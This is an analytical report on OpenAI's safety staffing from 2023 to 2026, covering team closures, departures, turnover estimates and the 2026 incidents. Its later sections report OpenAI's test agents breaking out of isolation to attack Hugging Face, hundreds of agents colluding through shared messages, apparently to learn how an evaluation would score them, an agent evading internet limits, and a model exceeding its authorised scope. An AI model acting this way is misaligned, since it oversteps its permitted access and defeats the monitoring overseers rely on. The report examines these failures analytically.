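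X also controlled the data on hate speech. It cut off the researchers' access during the study, leaving them with a smaller sample of ordinary posts for 2023. Gayo Avello said that academic access ended around September 2023 and that a study like this one was now basically impossible. The Commissioner could still make X report how many safety staff it had, but outside researchers could no longer measure what happened on the platform when that number changed. A regulator who wants to know whether staffing affects harm would therefore have to demand figures on both in the same notice.

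## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2025

Public information about OpenAI's safety staff comes mostly from company announcements, former employees and journalists, whereas X had to answer regulators' questions about its safety staff. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI closed two of its safety teams and reorganised a third. The most widely quoted figure from those years is one former employee's estimate that nearly half the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. OpenAI uses the term AGI for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

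### Superalignment and its promised computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Other staff already worked on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT.

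OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a fixed amount that would not grow as the company acquired more compute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, for example, the pledge would be 20 units, or an average of five a year. If the company then used 400 units in 2026, the team's five would be 1.25% of that year's total.

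The pledge also left the timing open. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or most of the total in the fourth year. All six of Kahn's sources said the team never received close to 20%. The company's quarterly budgets gave it far less, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for more chips between budgets. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

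These refusals were an earlier warning than the resignations. OpenAI could have tracked the share of the team's requests it granted, and a low share would have revealed the problem while the team was still fully staffed.

One of Kahn's sources said the problems had existed from the start, but five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. He did not formally leave until May 2024, so a headcount would have included him for about six months in which he played no part in running the team.

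### The team's closure

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that safety work had to keep improving to match each new model. They said they were willing to delay releases if models did not yet meet their safety bar. OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company.

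Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left the company, including Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. That August he said that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought people had given up one by one, without coordinating.

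Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave the estimate. He still had friends working on AGI safety there, but Goldman does not explain how he counted or which jobs qualified. The 30 apparently exclude staff who worked on the safety of existing models, whom she mentions separately. The estimate covers roughly the first eight months of 2024, and neither he nor Goldman mentions new hires. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. As Goldman reports it, the spokesperson did not dispute the estimate or offer another figure.

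Press reports support Kokotajlo's estimate, which implies 14 departures. Goldman and Transformer together name a similar number of people who left, 16 including Kokotajlo.

The starting figure of 30 is less certain. If Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed, adding the five members whom Transformer lists as having left since February gives about 30 for that team alone. The figure would then exclude people who worked on AGI safety elsewhere in the company, such as Kokotajlo. If the starting number was 40 and 14 left, the loss was 35% instead of 47%.

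Later articles made the estimate sound broader or larger. Two months later, Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. That phrase would also cover people who test current models. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, changed "nearly half" of the AGI safety staff to "more than half".

### Turnover under different definitions

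Kokotajlo's figures are consistent with more than one turnover rate, because the rate also depends on hiring. The table shows how six hypothetical hires would change it.

| Assumption | People who left | Average headcount | Turnover over eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hires | 14 | 23 | 61% |
| Six hires, all still there but not among the 16 | 14 | 26 | 54% |
| Six hires, all among the 16 | 20 | 23 | 87% |

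He seems to have followed the original 30 people, which makes the last row the least likely.

The rate also depends on whether "leaving" means leaving the company or leaving the team. Of the roughly 30 people in Superalignment at the start of 2024, five had left OpenAI by the time the team closed, or 17%. But all 30 had left the team, or 100%. The first figure implies that the reassigned researchers all continued their safety work, and the second that none of them did. (These are shares of the starting group, because dividing by average headcount makes little sense for a team that ends with nobody.)

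The departures are unlikely to be due to chance under any of these definitions. SignalFire's retention data imply that OpenAI as a whole lost about 18% of its employees a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose three or four people in eight months, and the probability of losing 14 or more would be a few in a million. Even if Kokotajlo had overlooked half the group and it had 60 members, the probability would be about 1%. These calculations assume that people leave independently, but the dispute over Altman's firing and the closure of Superalignment gave many members a reason to leave at the same time.

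Transformer instead counted how many contributors to a December 2023 post about grants for Superalignment research were still at OpenAI in May 2024. Excluding administrative and communications staff, only three of the ten remained. Goldman later listed one of the three, Collin Burns, among those who had left by August.

Anyone can check a fixed list of names, unlike an insider's estimate. But the number of listed people still at the company can only fall, however many others it hires. This list also included the head of social impact and the head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, whose main work was not safety. The 70% loss in five months therefore describes the contributors to one post and should not replace Kokotajlo's 47% as an estimate for the safety staff as a whole.

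Obsolete's author made a similar count over a longer period. Of 29 OpenAI authors on four papers from 2019 and 2020, some of whom may have been counted twice, five were still at OpenAI in October 2024. That is equivalent to losing about a third of the remaining group each year, so turnover among OpenAI's early policy and safety researchers may have been high long before 2024. Still, at that rate a group of 30 would lose about seven people in eight months, half as many as Kokotajlo reported.

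According to Obsolete, OpenAI's headcount rose from 770 in November 2023 to 1,700 by October 2024. Based on Kokotajlo's count of AGI safety staff, their share of the company fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. If none of the 30 had left, the share would still have dropped to 1.8%, so most of the fall came from growth elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2024) reported that new hires often had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing. Hiring more salespeople does not in itself create more models to check, so the falling share probably overstates the loss of safety capacity.

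### AGI Readiness

In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which advised on how to prepare the company and the world for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced this when he resigned after more than six years. The economic research group, until recently part of his team, moved under the company's new chief economist. OpenAI distributed the remaining staff among other teams, and Brundage helped transfer some projects to a new team, Mission Alignment.

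Brundage said he wanted more independence and found OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too restrictive. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. But he encouraged people to keep working at OpenAI, which offered to support his independent research. Meyer suggests Brundage may also have left because newly hired executives had gradually taken over parts of his job.

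Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, described the closure in court in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. The jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). Her testimony is still evidence that team members who could move to other jobs at OpenAI could not necessarily continue the same work.

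### Changes at the head of Preparedness

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him.

In spring 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* says OpenAI had not publicly announced Madry's move either. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee under Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over governance. Its leaders serve one-year terms.

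A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry was once the only person in a safety role with any real power. If that is true, moving him could have weakened oversight without changing the company's headcount.

On 27 December 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was hiring a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) named Madry as the previous head and did not mention Candela, which shows how easily outsiders can lose track of unannounced changes. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang) reported that Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro had been appointed. *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* (The Decoder) quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate".

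The search took 38 days from its announcement to the announcement of Scandinaro's appointment, but Candela had left the role about ten months before the appointment. Whether the post was vacant for all ten months depends on the definition of a vacancy. The American method would probably count only the 38 days of recruitment. The NHS method would count all ten months if OpenAI had kept funding the post, but none if it had abolished the post and later recreated it. OpenAI's account of shared responsibilities fits the second possibility better.

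Scandinaro had worked on safety at Anthropic, so filling the post at OpenAI meant a departure from another company's safety staff.

### Exit terms and the people who speak out

Kahn reported that until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or acknowledge that the clause existed. OpenAI could take back vested equity, the shares employees had already earned, from anyone who broke the agreement. Employees also heard that they would lose the shares if they refused to sign. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019, and the shares often made up most of a person's total pay.

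Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave details to Vox, which published them. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the company was fixing its paperwork.

In July 2024 the press reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement terms. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told five senators that the company would not enforce existing non-disparagement terms. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) notes an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Grassley (2024), another senator, asked for a copy of the revised agreements.

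Under the old terms, a former employee's silence did not show that they had left content. Because OpenAI withdrew the terms in May 2024, it is also hard to compare public criticism before and after that month. Suppose ten safety researchers leave every year, five of them because they think the company is careless. If one of the five speaks publicly under the old terms and four do so under the new ones, the number of publicly critical departures quadruples even though the same number of people leave for the same reasons. The terms did not silence everyone, since Leike published his criticism before OpenAI withdrew them.

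Fame has a similar effect, because a co-founder's resignation makes headlines while a junior researcher may leave unnoticed. Newspapers also rarely report that someone has stayed. The people who give outsiders figures may be unusually worried themselves. Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI, which is good evidence that he was sincere but doesn't make his count more accurate.

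A friendly farewell can be misleading too. Obsolete suggests that a departing researcher might avoid harsh criticism so as not to discourage other safety-minded people from joining, and offers this as one possible explanation of Brundage's tone.

### Safety work in the same period

Employees had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, according to the sources Meyer cites. This comes closer to measuring the oversight achieved than any staffing figure does, but it is incomplete without the number of testers. Ten people working for nine days put in as many person-days as three people working for 30 days.

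The closure of Superalignment can't explain the short test of GPT-4o, because OpenAI launched the model just before Sutskever and Leike left. In addition, the team's task was to prepare for future systems, not to test products. Pressure to release products may have caused both the staff shortage and the hurried test.

According to a Financial Times report cited by Obsolete, OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days by spring 2025. A company spokesperson called OpenAI's safety practices "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were unfair.

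OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. It had released Deep Research, a web research tool, weeks before publishing that tool's report, which did call it a frontier model. OpenAI did publish an updated version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see the update. But he criticised the company for quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models trained to perform better in risky fields, a change anyone can check by comparing the two texts.

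A late or missing report may mean that too few people were available to write it, or equally that managers decided it was unnecessary or could wait. Telling which happened would require knowing whether the safety staff had asked for more time.

Evidence on compute is also incomplete. In a July 2024 letter, published on the website of the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, the senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. OpenAI could have given that reply even if it had provided very little compute by then, since the original pledge ran until 2027.

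Published research is another measure of output. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to train models with human feedback, while nine papers assessed dangerous abilities. None were about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. The period ends too soon to show the effects of the departures, because research is often published months after the work is done.

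Delaney and colleagues also point out that companies may keep safety research private to protect commercial secrets or to avoid helping attackers. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on research about AGI risks. A drop in published papers after 2024 could therefore mean researchers did less safety research or the company let them publish less of it.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked OpenAI among the top performers. The ranking is relative, so OpenAI could have stayed near the top while its safety work declined.

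### Lost capacity or redistributed work

The departures and closures may mean that OpenAI lost safety capacity, because experienced people left and those who stayed no longer had a team, a budget or a leader with influence. They may also mean that OpenAI moved safety work closer to the researchers and engineers who build its models. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the people who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, and OpenAI had said when it announced Superalignment that it expected many teams to contribute.

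Both readings predict that the teams' names disappear and that some people leave. They differ in what should happen afterwards.

| Evidence | If capacity fell | If the work moved |
|---|---|---|
| Reassigned researchers' time on safety | Drops within months | Stays close to full-time |
| Unfinished safety projects | Most end | Other teams complete them |
| Compute for safety across the company | Falls or stays low | Holds steady or rises |
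| Recruitment | Specialists who leave have no successors | New staff replace lost expertise |

Little of this evidence is public. Campbell's testimony supports the first reading for at least one person's work. Burns was still at OpenAI when Superalignment closed but had left by late August, so within about three months the company had lost some expertise it might have redistributed. Brundage's transfer of projects to Mission Alignment supports the second reading, but it is not known whether the new team finished them.

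The evidence suggests that OpenAI lost capacity for long-term research. Many people left, including both leaders of the main team, after months in which OpenAI had refused the team compute. Researchers who move to another team also depend on that team's managers for time and money, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme.

People disagree about how much this loss matters. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun as critics who considered the focus on AGI risk overhyped. She also notes that AGI safety researchers had produced some of the most effective ways to control existing models. One example is training with human feedback, which Delaney and colleagues say began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. Losing such researchers may therefore prevent useful techniques from being developed, and the effects may take years to appear.

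The departures are weak evidence for or against OpenAI's capacity to test its current models, because most of the people who left had worked on other problems.

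## OpenAI's safety staff and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a host of AI models for other developers. The attack came within days of OpenAI's staff being told that the head of Safety Systems was leaving. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and the employee who led the writing of its safety reports had resigned. Because these events have dates, readers can check which staffing changes came before the incidents and whether they affected the people responsible for the controls that failed.

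| Date in 2026 | Safety staff | Incidents and responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | OpenAI announces a new head of Preparedness | |
| By 10 July | Johannes Heidecke, head of Safety Systems, says he is leaving; safety teams move under a research executive | |
| 11–13 July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 20 July | | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| July, day unknown | OpenAI disbands its Preparedness team, according to a press report it disputes | |
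| 26 August | | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the attack |
| 20–25 September | | An agent gets around limits on its internet access; OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | |
| 3 October | David Robinson publishes his reasons for resigning | |
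| 16 November | | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside evaluators |

### The week before the attack

Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and took over Safety Systems in 2024, when his predecessor left to help found a start-up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarised a 10 July Wired report that he had told staff he was leaving. OpenAI had just placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of both research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of safety exits and team closures.

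It is unclear whether Heidecke's post became vacant. Jackson Chen wrote in Engadget that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role (*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). According to Wired, however, Saachi Jain, who already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. An interim appointment like this leaves the appointee's old job empty unless someone takes it over.

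The attack began on 11 July, a day after Wired's report. A new reporting line can hardly have weakened a test environment overnight, although an observer who treats departures as a warning sign could count the attack as a successful prediction. Such coincidences are also common. If the press reported six changes to a company's safety staff a year, at random times, an incident would have about a 40% chance of falling within 30 days after one of them, even if staffing had no effect on incidents.

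OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave a more useful warning in his memo about the reorganisation. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In Chan and colleagues' terms, oversight demand was rising, and a senior manager knew it before the attack. Chen did not say whether the safety teams had grown to match. Outsiders learned of the memo only because someone showed it to a reporter.

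Mark Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. This is reasonable, since safety staff who hear about a model late have little time to test it. But the same executive now had to balance research goals against safety, much like the shuttle programme managers who funded NASA's safety work.

It is less clear when, or whether, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that it had done so in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) added OpenAI's response on 18 August that the team remained. The team's work included assessing cyber risks, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during a cyber evaluation. If OpenAI did break up the team, it did so closer to the July incident than Heidecke's exit. A breakup in the first week of July might have contributed to the incident,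 but one in the last week might have been a response to it. Monthly headcounts for the team would show whether its members had moved, but not whether they still did the same work.

### The controls that failed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

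At least two controls therefore failed. OpenAI had not kept the agents isolated from one another or from other companies' systems, and its monitoring did not lead anyone to stop them in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Press accounts of the investigation do not connect the attack to a lack of staff. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, describes METR and Redwood's findings about the size of the attack and the agents' behaviour. The Wall Street Journal's account, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, covers disagreements about METR's access. The lack of any such connection in these accounts is weak evidence that staffing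 was adequate, because METR conducted a limited inquiry into what the agents did. An inquiry into staffing would also have to establish who was supposed to watch the agents, how many other evaluations those people were running, and whether anyone had asked for more help.

| Staffing change | Timing relative to the July attack | Connection to the failed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heidecke's exit and the merger with research | Just before | Affected the leadership of the safety teams, but probably too late to change the evaluation |
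| Disputed closure of Preparedness | Same month, order unknown | The team assessed cyber risks |
| Three dismissals | About 11 weeks after | Two of the three helped investigate the attack, and both worked on monitoring |
| Robinson's resignation | About 11 weeks after | He led the writing of safety reports and had no known role in containing agents |

None of these changes is a convincing early warning of the July attack. Another failure followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The reorganisation is not needed to explain this failure, because OpenAI's agents had already escaped their restrictions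 in July, when the new structure was only days old. It could still have contributed, since it came more than two months before the September incident.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government sites over the summer. A pause can come days or months after the incident that prompted it, so an observer who dated incidents by the company's reaction could easily place a resignation before an incident it actually followed.

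The case of GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat in favour of OpenAI's safety capacity. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests and that OpenAI shelved its planned October release. Staff found a problem and managers acted on it, only months after the head of Safety Systems left. Including the shelved model in a count of incidents would wrongly record this success as a failure.

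OpenAI also reviewed what its agents had done in earlier months. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that the company had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

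These are allegations in a lawsuit, but 80 incidents would be a much larger sample than the handful the public knew about in July. With monthly staffing figures and the date each incident happened, rather than the date it was discovered, researchers could attempt a rough version of the within-hospital comparisons. They would also have to group incidents with a common cause, because 20 incidents caused by one badly isolated test environment would provide little more evidence about staffing than one would.

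### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it gives an answer. OpenAI's researchers used these chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three also say that Korbak was trying to find out why recent models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

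According to the Journal, the events leading to the dismissals began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, published a story claiming that a new technique made OpenAI's latest model more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused, but he also worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

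OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, who had helped METR analyse records of the attack. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

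The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing, and he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal about keeping models' reasoning visible, but said he had removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it.

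OpenAI told Wang that the reason was her repeated access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. They referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter described, but said they generally kept employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken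 its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem.

In both accounts, contact with outsiders was part of the reason for at least two of the dismissals. The accounts differ on whether the rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that an investigation like this had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked. Someone in Korbak's position could have broken a written policy while doing what colleagues had long accepted, so OpenAI's claim of a violation and the researchers' claim that the norms had changed could both be true.

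Public evidence doesn't settle the matter. In the researchers' favour, all three had recently expressed alarm about AI, and OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was. In OpenAI's favour, the investigation began after an apparent leak, and the company had not usually dismissed people for criticism alone. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer calling for slower AI development. In an earlier post quoted by thezvi, a newsletter about AI, Korbak said he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with OpenAI. A stronger test would compare the three with colleagues who handled information in the same way but had not criticised the company. If OpenAI only warned those colleagues, its explanation would be much less convincing.

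### The agreements with outside evaluators

The researchers feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators much less access. On 12 September Sam Altman had promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, so it did not end its work with METR, the worse of the two outcomes the researchers had feared.

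In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Evaluators can also ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

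Limits on evaluators' conversations with employees are especially relevant to staffing. An evaluator can test a safeguard without talking to anyone, but usually has to learn from employees that only one person understands it or that managers cut a test short. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

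Outside evaluators add capacity that a count of OpenAI's employees would miss. Apollo planned to have six people at OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years if they work full-time. That is less than the three person-years of work OpenAI loses each year without the dismissed researchers, and the evaluators need time to learn how the company works. But they are more independent of OpenAI's managers than employees are, so the two kinds of labour are not interchangeable.

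### Robinson's case for redundancy

Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", in a passage quoted by Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company calls its approach iterative deployment, which means it releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when they appear.

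This approach works when mistakes are small enough to correct. Robinson argued that it will fail with autonomous agents, and asked readers to imagine agents that act like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where redundant safeguards keep a single human error from causing a disaster.

The benefit of redundancy depends on whether the safeguards can fail together. Suppose a developer has three checks, each of which misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same action one time in 1,000. But if the same overworked team runs every check and is too rushed to do any of them properly in one week out of 20, all three could fail that week, which raises the risk to about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. An overworked team can therefore leave a company with several safeguards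 but very little redundancy, even when no job is vacant.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson as saying that AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. He also said that before building significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He objected to a culture that starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and he did not present hiring as the solution. More safety staff would help only if managers gave them the time to build redundant checks and the power to delay a launch.

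OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. It also said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its pause in September supports this claim, but it came after OpenAI's agents had already escaped their restrictions. Robinson wanted safeguards that prevent a serious failure, so the pause doesn't fully address his concern.

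He resigned after the Hugging Face attack, which he used as an example, so his resignation could not have served as a warning of it. His testimony is still informed, because he had seen how OpenAI prepared for 12 launches.

### Resignations, dismissals and transfers

Resignations can be a result of safety incidents rather than a warning of them. Jacob Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the attack had shocked him, and he resigned from Anthropic days later. Robinson also left after a summer of incidents. If safety staff tend to leave after incidents, turnover will be highest just after one, and an analyst who compared yearly totals could mistake the departures for a cause of the incidents.

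A dismissal is the employer's decision, so it is little evidence of whether the employee had lost confidence in the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they were immensely proud to have worked at OpenAI. Their departures also came from one investigation, so they were not independent events. But a dismissal can change how remaining staff behave. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they encourage such debates and do not dismiss people for raising concerns.

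If Korbak is right, the dismissals did more damage than the loss of three people alone, because the company may hear about fewer problems. An outside observer would then see fewer complaints and could wrongly conclude that conditions had improved. Confidential staff surveys might show whether there were fewer problems or only fewer complaints, if employees trusted the surveys to be confidential.

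Transfers are the easiest staffing changes to miss. The July reorganisation moved whole teams to a new executive without necessarily changing their headcount. It may have given them more influence over research or made them more dependent on it. One disagreement gives limited evidence of how the new structure worked. During the Hugging Face investigation, Glaese wanted to keep outside evaluators from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. The disagreement shows that the executive in charge of safety was also responsible for protecting intellectual property, which conflicted with giving an investigator access. It does not show that Glaese neglected safety, since any company would want to protect its designs.

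### Whether the 2024 departures foretold the incidents

The departures of senior researchers and leaders from OpenAI in 2024 are weak evidence that turnover predicts incidents like those of 2026. Fortune's list from August 2024 included the co-founder John Schulman and seven other researchers, besides Sutskever and Leike. But about 26 months passed between the closure of Superalignment and the Hugging Face attack, and an incident is fairly likely over such a long period whether or not the departures mattered.

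Under the invented rates used earlier, a company with a full safety team has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year, and so a 38% chance of at least one in 26 months. If a depleted team doubles the yearly chance to 40%, the 26-month chance rises to 67%, which is only about 1.7 times as high. Someone who began with even odds that the 2024 departures had raised the risk this much should therefore become modestly more confident after an incident, moving from 50% to about 64%.

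The comparison with other developers weakens the prediction further. Anthropic also had incidents in which safety controls failed, although SignalFire had found that Anthropic kept employees longer than OpenAI did. Companies that build more capable agents may have more incidents regardless of turnover, because those agents are better at getting around restrictions.

A count of OpenAI's 2024 departures alone leaves out the safety staff who had joined by 2026 and the formal oversight the company added. Wang returned in 2025, and Korbak and Balesni joined after leading a paper that year on monitoring models' reasoning. All three arrived after Superalignment closed and worked on problems close to its original purpose. In September 2024, OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, as NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety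 team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* reported.

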